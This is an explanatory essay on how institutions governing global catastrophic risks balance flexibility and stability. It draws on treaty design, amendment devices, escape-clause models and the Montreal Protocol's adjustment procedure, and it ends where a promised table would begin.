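# Institutional Flexibility in Governing Global Catastrophic Risks

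## How catastrophic risks change and how rules can follow

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, very large volcanic eruptions and some uses of artificial intelligence. States, and lately companies, try to contain such risks through institutions: treaties, laws, the bodies that administer them, and written policies. Drafters base a rule on the science and technology of the time, but the risk keeps changing afterwards. The flexibility of an institution (some authors write "adaptiveness") is its ability to change its rules, scope or methods when a risk, or the understanding of it, changes. Its stability is the degree to which those bound by a rule can rely on it to stay in force and unchanged. An institution that has to work for decades needs both, but increasing one tends to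 reduce the other.

### How large a catastrophe has to be

There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophic risk. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), which popularized the term, acknowledged at the outset that it "lacks a sharp definition" and gave two examples instead. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars of damage would not count, but an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars would, even if some region of the world escaped it. Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately left the range in between vague because they saw no need yet for a precise threshold.

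Other authors set very different thresholds. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, include risks likely to harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of dollars. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, require a plausible path to the loss of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million deaths, which is eighty times the upper marker of 2008. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, traces the ten per cent figure to a 2016 publication of the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that funds work on these risks. It also describes a stricter 2022 proposal by Kemp and other colleagues, which requires the death of a quarter of humanity and severe disruption of critical systems such as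 food. This higher threshold was intended to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those that people have already lived through.

The choice of definition affects which events count as global catastrophes. The 1918 influenza killed at most about 100 million people, or 5.4 per cent of the population of the time, by the highest estimate that Sundaram and Mani cite. Bostrom and Cirkovic call it a global catastrophe, but its death toll fell well short of a tenth of humanity. COVID-19 has 7 million recorded deaths and perhaps as many as 20 million in all, so whether it passes the 10 million mark depends on which count one accepts. It easily passes Fisher and Sandberg's test, which counts people harmed as well as people killed.

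Official documents mostly set no numerical threshold or use a different one. The definition that Congress enacted in 2022, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, contains no number and refers to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". By contrast, one AI developer's safety policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces in part, covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Several thousand deaths would fall below even the lower of the two 2008 markers.

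The loose definition is usually good enough for judging institutions. Sundaram and Mani observe that governments organise their rules around types of hazard and rarely around the size of the outcome. The treaty against biological weapons, for example, covers a small attack as well as one that could end in global disaster. A numerical threshold matters when a document attaches duties to it, because someone then has to decide whether a given danger meets it.

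### Four ways a risk can change

Sometimes the hazard itself changes. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) explains that melting ice, thawing permafrost and dying forests can each speed up the warming that caused them. The danger from the next tonne of carbon dioxide therefore depends on how much has already been emitted, and a limit that was once adequate may become too loose as the climate changes.

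In other cases the hazard stays the same but people learn more about it. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcanic eruption this century at about 1 in 10,000, whereas Cassidy and Mani, in work that Sundaram and Mani describe, put the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation at as much as 1 in 6. The gap overstates the disagreement because the estimates measure slightly different outcomes (an existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers). But volcanoes did not become more active between the two estimates, so a government that spent more on monitoring them after reading the second would be responding only to new knowledge.

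A third kind of change is in the number of actors able to cause the harm. In his foreword to the 2008 volume, the astronomer Martin Rees warned that synthetic biology could make lethal pathogens so cheap to produce that a single fanatic might manage it without an organised network. Treaties between states are poorly suited to this change because their drafters assumed that states would hold the weapons. In 2004 the UN Security Council tried to fill part of the gap with Resolution 1540, which deals with the possible spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups and individuals.

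Finally, risks become linked. In Fisher and Sandberg's example, warming lengthens growing seasons and lets more pests survive from one season to the next. The resulting food shortages can contribute to revolution and war, and war cuts food supplies again. Arms-control specialists worry about similar links between military systems. In the *Conclusion* to the foundation's 2026 report, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape cite researcher Wilfred Wan's warning that nuclear forces are now entangled with computer networks and satellites, so a misreading or technical fault in one domain could start an escalation in another. Even a well-written treaty limiting missiles may not cover the satellites that warn of a missile attack.

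Researchers were late to study links of this kind. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) maps the field from 3,437 documents. It describes how early work assessed large hazards one at a time, and how critics then called this too simple and researchers paid more attention to vulnerability, meaning how badly a society suffers when a hazard strikes. The four kinds of change also overlap in practice. Research from 2021, which Sundaram and Mani summarise, found that eruptions well below the largest size could do global damage if they struck near clusters of shipping lanes and submarine cables. This finding improved understanding of an old hazard and also identified a new link, because the cables were built only recently.

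### Drift

Drift occurs when a rule loses its intended effect because the world has changed but the rule's text has not. It is easiest to see in numerical limits.

Suppose a law requires safety tests for any AI model trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetical steps of a computer. Legislators chose this cutoff, called a compute threshold, because only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, exceeded it when they voted. If better training methods halve the computation needed for any given level of ability every year, then after t years a developer can match the models that were once at the threshold with 10^24 / 2^t operations. After three years, that is 1.25 × 10^23, an eighth of the threshold. A developer could then train a model as capable as the ones the legislators had in mind without having to test it, even though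 the law has not changed.

Technology can also make a limit a poor guide to danger by making it too broad. If computing becomes so cheap that ordinary firms routinely train models above the limit, the same law will cover hundreds of unremarkable systems and leave the regulator less time for each.

Delay makes rules harder to revise. Mineur and colleagues cite Denise Garcia, a scholar of international relations, who argues that regulation has moved too slowly as AI has spread rapidly into military command and control, and that such systems become extremely difficult to constrain once armed forces have built them into their operations. A revision made after a technology is established faces opposition that did not exist when the rule was written.

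Unwarranted weakening is the loosening of a rule under political or commercial pressure, without new evidence that the risk is smaller. Unlike drift, which happens when nobody acts, it requires someone to act. Scholars disagree about how flexible such institutions should be because a procedure that makes it easy to correct a drifting limit may make it just as easy to relax a sound one.

### The parts that can be fixed or adjustable

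An institution's founders can fix some of its features and leave others open, so it makes little sense to call a whole treaty flexible or rigid. These features include its aim, scope, lists and numbers, methods of checking, membership and duration.

Founders of institutions fix the aim more often than any other part. As Rhodes and Kemp explain, the conventions against biological and chemical weapons both prohibit using biology or chemistry for non-peaceful purposes. Their member states have repeatedly affirmed that this covers every scientific advance in the relevant fields. Because the drafters defined the ban by purpose, it covers a newly invented toxin from the start.

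Scope is the range of things the rules apply to. States can widen the scope of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons used in war, by adding protocols for new categories, as they did for blinding lasers. But they don't always use this option. Talks on bringing autonomous weapons under the convention had produced no result when Rhodes and Kemp wrote, mainly because the great powers showed little interest.

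Lists and numbers, such as a schedule of controlled chemicals or a ceiling on production, turn a rule's aim into something an official can apply. They are the parts of the rule most likely to become outdated as the risk changes.

Institutions that otherwise look alike can check compliance very differently. The chemical convention has an organisation of around 500 people, by Rhodes and Kemp's count, whose inspectors verify compliance. The biological convention had a support unit of three people and no verification, after negotiations to create a verification system failed in the early 2000s. Its ban is broad enough to cover a new pathogen as soon as it appears, but the convention doesn't give inspectors the right to search for one.

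Membership can be open to all or depend on a qualification. Both arrangements exist in the work on asteroids. Any UN member state can seek to join the UN committee on outer space, while the advisory group that plans deflection missions admits only those able to contribute to a space mission. Finally, duration can be indefinite or limited. The UN's Hyogo Framework on disaster risk covered 2005 to 2015, and states replaced it with the Sendai Framework, which runs to 2030.

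### Devices for change

The oldest way to update rules is amendment, a formal change to a treaty or law that usually needs ratification by states or a vote of the legislature. Ratification is slow, and states that decline to ratify a treaty amendment often remain bound by the old text, so members end up with different obligations.

Three other devices shorten that path. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, an adjustment changes the limits on substances the treaty already lists and binds every party without new ratification. Under an opt-out procedure, a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline. Through delegated power, a legislature lets an executive body change only specified parts of a law, commonly its technical annexes or thresholds.

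A review clause requires the responsible body to re-examine a rule at set times, but not necessarily to change it. The US statute of 2022 similarly requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic risk within a year and then every ten years. The report must assess the risks, but no rule has to change as a result, and ten years is a long interval for a technology that changes as fast as AI. A fixed term goes further than a review clause because it ends a rule or treaty on a set date unless the parties renew it, whereas a rule with only a review clause stays in force if nobody acts.

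A trigger is a measurable event or finding, rather than a date, that activates a duty or power defined in advance. Mineur and colleagues give the example of asteroids, where a probability of impact above one per cent mobilises a coordinated international response. They contrast this with the collapse of the Atlantic current system that carries warm water north, which they consider far more probable but which has no comparable mechanism. A trigger needs a measurable quantity agreed on beforehand, and few other fields can match the confidence with which astronomers calculate an orbit.

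Planned adaptation combines a prior commitment to re-examine a rule with an organised effort to produce new evidence for the review. With a review clause alone, officials can reach the scheduled review knowing no more than they did when they last considered the rule.

### What stability gives

Stable rules help the companies and states bound by them to plan ahead. A chemical company that builds a factory for a safer substitute needs the ban on the old product to be in force when the factory opens, which may be years later. A state that destroys its stock of a weapon cannot quickly rebuild it, and acts in the belief that its rivals will still be under the same ban in twenty years. Stability also helps officials, who can answer a request for an exemption by pointing to a text they have no power to change.

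A rule can even come to bind more states as it ages. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and biological agents in war, and states have come to accept it as customary international law. Rhodes and Kemp note that such law applies to every state, whether or not it has joined the later conventions. The prohibition would have been less likely to gain that status if states had renegotiated it every few years.

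### Seven cases

How much stability an institution gives up depends heavily on the method it uses to adapt, and the seven cases compared here each use a different one. The Montreal Protocol uses adjustments. The biological and chemical weapons conventions define their bans by purpose, and the chemical convention adds technical lists. Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have used fixed terms. The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the international spread of disease, change through an opt-out procedure. The EU AI Act delegates power over its compute threshold to the European Commission, while US laws on frontier AI leave changes to legislatures and provide them with advice. AI developers' own safety policies have the simplest method, which is that the company can rewrite them.

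## The arguments for making rules easy or hard to change

Researchers who study complex systems mostly favour flexible institutions, because they doubt that anyone can write a good rule for a complex risk at the first attempt. Economists and scholars of international relations have worried more about commitment. Some have built formal models of when a state gains from having a way out of an agreement and when it would do better without one.

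### The argument from complexity

Kreienkamp and Pegram (2020), in *Governing Complexity*, distinguish complicated problems from complex ones. A complicated problem (their example is a jet engine) may have many parts, but the relations between them are fixed, so experts can take it apart, find out what causes what, and rely on the answer later. In a complex problem, the parts react to one another and to what a government does, so a measure that worked once may fail the next time.

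The COVID-19 pandemic posed both complicated and complex problems. Developing and distributing a vaccine was largely a complicated problem that suited expert planning and a clear division of tasks. Persuading people to take the vaccine was a complex problem, as was managing lockdowns, which also affected supply chains and food supplies.

For complicated problems, Kreienkamp and Pegram accept the traditional sequence, in which officials analyse the problem, choose the best solution and enforce it. For complex ones, they recommend starting with a "good enough" design and changing it in small steps as patterns emerge. Designers set a general direction and some outer limits, try several approaches at once and put more resources into those that do well. They also tolerate overlap between institutions, even though it looks wasteful, so that one can take over if another fails.

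This argument is stronger for some catastrophic risks than for others. Kreienkamp and Pegram rate asteroid impacts and nuclear war as relatively low in complexity, since asteroids come from outside human systems and few people make the key decisions about nuclear war. They also count the Montreal Protocol as a success for the older, top-down approach, yet its adjustment procedure makes it one of the more flexible treaties. A complicated problem can need flexible rules too, if the facts about it are likely to change.

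Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies the complexity argument to AI. Developers may split up or relabel a system to keep it out of a regulated category, so the harm moves elsewhere while compliance appears to improve. Paz concludes that regulators should treat each policy as a hypothesis and revise it as they learn. The argument is theoretical, and the remedy may be open to the same problem, since firms that adapt to a rule will presumably also try to influence its revision.

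### Five conditions and their use to a designer

Fisher and Sandberg try to derive requirements for governance from the way linked risks behave. They list five conditions that they consider necessary, and add that there may be others:

1. Recognition: decision-makers accept that certainty and full control are usually out of reach.
2. Flexibility and speed: they can decide quickly enough to cope with sudden, irreversible change.
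3. Integrated monitoring and action: they watch the main features of the system and act on what they see.
4. Cooperation and coordination: individuals, groups and states act together.
5. Resilience and preparedness: they invest beforehand in recovering from a shock or adapting to it.

Fisher and Sandberg then scored 14 proposed approaches to governance against the list. Three met all five conditions and two came close, but Fisher and Sandberg knew of no existing system that met all five. They based the scores on their own reading of each proposal and recorded them as plus signs, some with question marks. The scores don't measure degree, so a plus for flexibility could mean that changing a rule takes a week or five years.

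The list is reasonably good for finding gaps. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention clearly falls short on monitoring because it has no verification system. The list is much less useful for choosing between a two-thirds vote and consensus, or between a review every two years and every ten. Some of the conditions also conflict in practice. Fisher and Sandberg argue that speed is generally unachievable without cooperation, but they also cite the "Law of the Least Ambitious Programme", the principle that joint action tends to go only as far as the least enthusiastic party will accept. Admitting more states may therefore improve coordination but slow every decision.

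Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, one of the approaches that passed their test, gives designers more detailed guidance. Planners list the available actions, estimate a "sell-by date" for each, map the routes from one action to the next, and choose the triggers for switching. The compute threshold in the earlier example loses half its force every year. If officials can tolerate drift by a factor of four, it has a sell-by date of two years, and they can schedule its replacement when they adopt it.

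Officials would still have to choose the trigger carefully. Fisher and Sandberg warn of Goodhart's Law, the tendency of an indicator to become less informative once officials make it a target. A schedule for revision also does not settle who should have the power to revise, or what would stop them from loosening a sound rule.

### The argument for commitment

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic argument for making a government's policies hard to change. They showed that a policy can be the best option when a government announces it but not after people have acted on it, a problem economists call time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for dams to protect them. Once the houses are there, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this and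 build, and the government ends up paying for the dams. It would have done better if it had been unable to change its policy, even though its officials made a sensible decision at every stage.

The same logic applies to the chemical company that needs a ban to last until its new factory pays off. Suppose the factory costs 100 units and earns 30 a year for five years while the ban lasts. If the ban is secure, the firm earns 150 and builds. If the government may lift the ban after two years, the firm can count on only 60, and the other 90 depends on the ban surviving. Ignoring interest, the firm builds only if it puts the chance of survival above 40/90, or about 44 per cent. Doubt about the ban can therefore help to bring it down, because if firms put the chance lower than that, nobody makes the substitute, the ban becomes more painful, and the government has a better reason to lift it.

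Frequent revision also gives opponents of a rule more chances to weaken it. If each review has a 5 per cent chance of weakening the rule without good reason, the chance that this happens at least once in ten reviews is about 40 per cent. Firms that pay to comply with a rule have good reason to attend every review, while each person it protects has only a small stake in any one review. Kreienkamp and Pegram acknowledge this danger, citing research suggesting that complexity may favour well-resourced actors, who can impose their own framing of a problem through informal channels. They want institutions that resist capture, but concede that no authority above states can meaningfully penalise powerful violators.

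Making a rule hard to change moves much of the lobbying to the drafting stage, where a concession an industry wins becomes as hard to remove as the rest of the text.

Commitments matter most when breaking them is most tempting, as it often is in a crisis. In *Is global governance fit for crisis?*, Faude and Abbott compare the financial crisis of 2008 with the COVID-19 pandemic. In the financial crisis, formal bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization supplied emergency finance and discouraged protectionism, while the informal G20 and agreements between central banks allowed quick coordination. The response to COVID-19 relied much more on flexible partnerships, which produced the vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX, but wealthy countries had made no strong binding commitment to it and bypassed it. Faude and Abbott conclude that a resilient system needs both kinds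 of institution. Two cases can't establish that, and these two also differ in an important way, since central banks can create money at will but vaccine doses were scarce.

### What states learn after they sign

The prospect of a long commitment can delay the start of cooperation. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) discusses the political scientist James Fearon's argument that the more states value the future, the harder they bargain over the initial terms, because they expect to live with their share for a long time.

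Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models one way round this, a limited-term agreement that states can renegotiate when the term ends. States sign without knowing how the agreement will divide the gains between them, and they find out by living under it. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they want a limited term with renegotiation. They want it less when there is more noise, meaning variation in outcomes that does not come from the agreement itself, because noise reduces what they can learn before they renegotiate. Her case study is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose negotiators chose an initial fixed term.

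Noise can make a review uninformative, as a simple illustration shows (this is not Koremenos's own model). Suppose that a state gains an average of 10 units a year if the agreement favours it and 4 if it does not, a gap of 6, and that unrelated factors make its yearly results vary with a standard deviation of s. After n years, the error in its average result is about s/√n. If the state wants the gap to be twice that error before it draws a conclusion, it needs n = (2s/6)² years. That is one year if s = 3 but sixteen if s = 12, in which case a review after five years would mostly reopen the dispute without settling it.

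In a later paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) tests whether states behave as such models predict. She hypothesizes that states use fixed terms more when uncertainty is greater, more when they are more averse to risk, and less when fixed terms are more burdensome. Data from a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security strongly supported all three hypotheses.

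She later described a larger dataset in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019), with 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004 drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series. One set of coders judged the problem that each agreement addressed and a separate set recorded its design, so that knowing one would not bias the other. The coders found high uncertainty about future conditions in 60 per cent of the agreements. More than half of all the agreements had a fixed term. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) reports that over 80 per cent of the economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

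The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to support the price of coffee, is Koremenos's clearest example of how a fixed term can help. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Neither side had to win permanently, because the agreement would expire. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the first agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 one. Koremenos argues that these temporary agreements required members to change their behaviour more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did. Even if the comparison is imperfect, an agreement's long life does not prove that its members are seriously committed to it.

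Her data show what governments choose, which is weaker evidence about what works, and they include only agreements that states concluded. The harm from letting a coffee quota system expire is also limited, since exporters get a lower price and can try again the next year.

Learning can also end an agreement that was worth keeping. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models two parties who know that an agreement favours one of them but not which. Disputes gradually reveal the answer, and either party may leave at any time. In an early version of the model, a party left once it was sufficiently convinced that the agreement favoured the other, and agreements generally lasted too long or ended too soon. Vague terms slowed the learning and prolonged agreements. The states in Koremenos's account gain from learning how an agreement affects them, partly because they have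 a fixed term and a set date to renegotiate. Without those, the same information may only lead one side to leave.

### Why an escape has to cost something

An escape clause lets a state suspend its obligations for a time without breaking or leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner ask how expensive it should be to use one. Their model has two identical countries that trade a single good, with one firm in each. A government values its consumers' welfare CS, its firm's profits Π and its tariff revenue R, so that its benefit in any period is

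W = CS + γΠ + R.

The weight γ stands for the firm's political influence. It changes unpredictably from one period to the next because of a price shock, a new technology or a shift in domestic politics.

Both governments do better if both keep their tariffs low than if both raise them, but each does best by raising its own while the other holds back. The one-period gain from breaking the agreement, B, rises with γ. Without an escape clause the only deterrent is the end of cooperation. If P is the average value of a period of cooperation, N the average value of a period without it, and δ the weight a government gives to the next period relative to this one, cooperation survives every shock only if

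largest possible B < δ(P − N)/(1 − δ).

A single period of extreme lobbying can push B over that line, and then the agreement collapses for good.

An escape clause adds another option, which costs k to use. At some cost K, a government would be indifferent between paying to escape and abandoning the agreement forever. If B is below k, the government keeps to the rule. If B is above k and k is no more than K, it pays, raises its tariff for a while and then returns to cooperation. If both B and k exceed K, it leaves.

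Suppose, for illustration, that B is 1 in a quiet year, 4 in a tense year and 9 in a very bad one, and that K is 6. If k is 0.5, the government escapes every year and the agreement has no effect. If k is 8, the government complies in quiet and tense years but quits in the first very bad one. If k is 5, it escapes only in very bad years and always comes back. Rosendorff and Milner prove that negotiators in their model choose a penalty no higher than K. They also find that nobody has to enforce the payment, because a state pays to keep its reputation, and the institution only has to confirm that it has paid.

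Trade law offers some evidence that governments avoid an escape clause when using it carries a penalty. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept retaliation. States invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used the antidumping rules, which require no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970. The main clause also required stricter proof of injury, which may explain part of the difference. But negotiators evidently thought that the penalty mattered. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, they removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape, hoping to draw governments back from the other methods.

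The model does not apply directly to catastrophic risk. A trading partner can accept compensation for a lost market, but no payment makes up for a pandemic that begins during a temporary suspension of safety rules. Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms control treaties have mostly lacked escape clauses, and suggest that leaders face fewer domestic shocks in that field. The greater danger of a short lapse seems at least as good an explanation. The model also leaves out scientific evidence. In it, a government uses the escape clause because lobbying is strong, whether or not the rule has become mistaken. A safety institution would want its rules to be hard to loosen when only pressure supports the change, and easy when new findings do. It might make loosening harder by requiring a published risk assessment, a waiting period or a larger majority.

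Scholars also disagree about whether letting states out of their obligations makes an agreement more or less ambitious. Helfer (2013), in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares flexibility clauses to insurance because a government will accept demanding obligations more readily if it can revise or renounce them when the benefits fall short. By contrast, *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, a CESifo working paper, presents a model in which the possibility that a state will leave reduces how much cooperation is worth starting. The two results concern partly different things, since a temporary escape keeps a state inside the agreement while exit ends its participation. Designers can therefore reasonably allow temporary escapes but make exit difficult.

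### What the models leave out

Koremenos, Rosendorff and Milner belong to the rational design school of research, which explains the features of institutions as deliberate choices by states pursuing their interests. Alexander Wendt (2001), in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*, praised the project on its own terms but objected that it neglected rival explanations and the deeper causes behind the explanations it did consider. He also distinguished explaining past institutions from making new ones. A designer needs to know which institutions are effective and which values they should serve, and can't learn either from a study of why states chose a fixed term.

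Wendt also questions how well designers understand their own situation, a doubt Kreienkamp and Pegram take up. Early in the process, designers can be wrong about the main issue, the relevant parties and even their own interests. If so, a clause that looks like a clever precaution may be left over from a misunderstanding.

*Design in Context* (2014) criticises rational design for ignoring agreements that the same partners already have with each other. Past successes should influence the terms of the next treaty, so two agreements may share a clause because diplomats reused text that had worked. Rosendorff and Milner recognise that assuming identical countries limits their model. They expect a government that special interests capture easily to want a small penalty for using an escape clause, and one that resists capture to want a large one. Two such governments would have to negotiate over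 this disagreement, which the model leaves out.

### A worked comparison

The arguments so far can be put into one sum. The figures here are an illustration and describe no actual institution.

In a hypothetical case, a rule has a 30 per cent chance of becoming wrong, and a wrong rule does 10 units of harm a year. An easy amendment procedure would correct it five years sooner than a slow one, so the expected benefit is 0.30 × 10 × 5 = 15 units. Reopening the rule takes staff time and creates uncertainty, which together count as 2 units of harm. It also carries a 20 per cent chance of unwarranted weakening, which would do 40 units of harm. The expected harm is therefore 2 + (0.20 × 40) = 10 units, and the easy procedure has an expected net benefit of 5 units.

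The easy procedure is better until the chance of weakening, p, reaches 32.5 per cent, where the two sides are equal (2 + 40p = 15). This threshold depends on how much damage weakening does. If a weakened rule does 400 units of damage instead of 40, the easy procedure is better only while p is below 3.25 per cent, and few people could estimate a political probability that finely. For the worst risks, then, the choice between easy and slow change depends heavily on a number that nobody knows well, so it makes sense to look for procedures that directly reduce the chance of weakening.

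### Rules that can only be tightened

Under a one-way rule, those in charge may make the rule stricter but not looser. Kreienkamp and Pegram mention a similar but weaker procedure, the Paris Agreement's cycle of "pledge, review, and ratchet", which aims to raise ambition gradually.

In the worked example, a one-way rule removes the chance of weakening, leaving only the 2 units lost to reopening. If every error made the rule too loose, the net gain would rise from 5 to 13. But some rules turn out too strict because the risk was smaller than people feared. Suppose the 30 per cent chance of error is split into a 20 per cent chance that the rule becomes too loose and a 10 per cent chance that it becomes too strict. Early tightening is then worth 0.20 × 10 × 5 = 10.

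If the slow procedure can no longer loosen the over-strict rule, the rule still causes a loss of 10 units a year after the date when slow amendment would have corrected it. The expected loss is 1 unit for each further year. The table compares three designs against a rule that only the slow procedure can change.

| Design | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to change in both directions | 15 | 10 | 5 |
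| Easy to tighten, slow to loosen | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Easy to tighten, impossible to loosen | 10 | 2, plus 1 for each further year | 8, minus 1 for each further year |

The rule that can be tightened but never loosened does worse than the freely adjustable one after three more years, and after eight it does worse than having no easy procedure at all. Keeping a slow procedure for loosening the rule avoids that loss, provided lobbyists cannot get through it more often than before.

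A less visible drawback is that officials may hesitate to tighten a rule if they know they can't easily undo the change. If they therefore corrected only 60 per cent of the rules that had become too loose, the gain would fall from 10 to 6 and the net result from 8 to 4, below that of the freely adjustable design.

Over-strict rules can lead to deaths as well as financial costs. Fisher and Sandberg cite research suggesting that doubts about the AstraZeneca vaccine, which led some governments to hold back its use, may have caused excess deaths. They also describe a paradox in precaution, where a ban on risky research may block the only route to a solution. A one-way rule makes either mistake harder to reverse.

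### When the first failure may be the last

The step-by-step revision that complexity theorists recommend assumes that an institution can survive its mistakes. Kreienkamp and Pegram want experiments that are "safe-to-fail", because small, contained failures can teach people how a system behaves, but a failure that spreads through the whole system would be catastrophic. They point out that the world could expect to recover from COVID-19 but might not be able to expect that after a deadlier pandemic.

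Institutions therefore cannot wait for a disaster before correcting a rule that governs the worst risks, and a record without disasters is weak evidence of how likely one is. Suppose that a catastrophe has the same chance of occurring every year and that none has occurred in 80 years. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that record is compatible with an annual chance as high as 3.7 per cent, which would make a catastrophe about 98 per cent likely over the next century. The record is also compatible with an annual chance near zero, so a review board that looked only at past catastrophes could defend almost any rule.

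Fisher and Sandberg explain that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden shift, so a regulator who monitors recovery times may have a chance to act. Other shifts come with no warning. Researchers who look for warning signs only in systems that later collapsed will also overestimate how well those signs predict collapse.

Near misses provide more observations than catastrophes do. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missile launches that had not taken place, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Investigators can learn from such an event which safeguard failed and which one held. It is harder to estimate a probability from near misses. If there were eight comparable alarms in 80 years, and each had a one in fifty chance of ending in war, the annual risk from false alarms would be 0.1 × 0.02,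 or 0.2 per cent. Investigators can count the alarms, but they have to rely on judgement for the one in fifty chance, because none of the alarms led to war.

Small-scale trials and simulations can replace part of the missing experience. A health ministry can test a containment plan in one city, and Paz recommends computer models in which regulators can watch simulated firms respond to a draft rule. Kreienkamp and Pegram caution that a policy that succeeds in a local trial may not work at a larger scale. Some experiments are also dangerous. Altering a pathogen to study how it might cause a pandemic can make it spread more easily or cause worse disease.

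All of this evidence is easier to dispute than a disaster. An industry can argue that a near miss proves its safeguards work, while its critics argue that the safeguards nearly failed. Planned adaptation depends on collecting such evidence before the review begins, but the people who hold it may have reasons to withhold it. If every reported near miss automatically tightened the rules, operators would have a strong incentive to report fewer. American aviation addresses this problem by having pilots report safety incidents confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

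## How the Montreal Protocol tightens limits without new ratifications

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams because they hardly react with anything near the ground. That stability also lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985, scientists discovered a growing hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and researchers who travelled there the next year traced it to CFCs (Winn, 2026, *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*).

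The cuts that governments agreed to in September 1987 were modest. The original *Montreal Protocol* required each party to halve its production and consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the late 1990s. For halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, it required only that production and consumption stop increasing.

Even if emissions had been halved immediately, the problem would have kept growing. A rough calculation for CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam, shows why. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, give the gas an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years. About 1.7 per cent of it therefore breaks down each year, which in the late 1980s came to roughly 100 gigagrams (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes). Emissions were then about 350 gigagrams a year. Halving them to 175 would still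 have added about 75 gigagrams a year to the atmosphere.

The evidence became stronger within months. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists led by NASA, reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere. Later that month DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. By the time the treaty entered into force in January 1989, its main limit was too weak.

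### How an adjustment works

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* lets the parties correct such limits by adjusting the figures for how strongly each listed substance depletes ozone, and the amount and timing of the cuts. Any party can propose a change, but the parties must base their decision on the expert assessments that the treaty requires. The secretariat must send the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must try for consensus first. They can vote only as a last resort, and the proposal then needs the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting.

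In the 1987 version, that two-thirds also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, so a few heavy users could together block a change. An amendment adopted in London in 1990, published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat, replaced this condition. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. If 140 developing countries and 50 others voted, a proposal would need 127 votes, with at least 71 from the first group and 26 from the second, so the developing countries could not pass it alone even though they have more than 127 votes.

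Under paragraph 9(d), reproduced in the treaty record *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, adjustments bind all parties, including those that voted against them, and normally take effect six months after the UN notifies the parties. A government accepts this in advance when it ratifies the Protocol. It can avoid an adjustment only by withdrawing from the whole treaty with a year's notice, whereas an opt-out procedure would let it object and keep its old obligations. Withdrawal is unattractive because the parties restrict trade in the controlled substances with states outside the treaty.

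The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so nobody knows how a large state would react to losing a vote. The possibility of a vote may still make consensus easier, since a lone objector knows that the others could outvote it.

Article 2(9) also allows adjustments that loosen a limit. In Quito in 2018, the parties used it to widen the permitted uses of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) during the last years of their phase-out. HCFCs are weaker ozone depleters that had replaced many CFCs. The additions were small and included servicing existing fire-suppression equipment and some work on rocket engines. The main protection against larger concessions is the need for consensus, or at least for broad support from both groups of countries.

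### Why new substances take longer

The parties can adjust limits only on substances that the treaty already lists. Adding a substance or a new kind of obligation, such as a licensing system for trade, requires an amendment. Each amendment so far has needed 20 ratifications to enter into force, and it binds only the states that have ratified it. A later adjustment that tightens the limits on a substance therefore does not bind a state that never ratified the amendment listing it.

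The table shows how long each set of changes took to enter into force after the parties adopted it.

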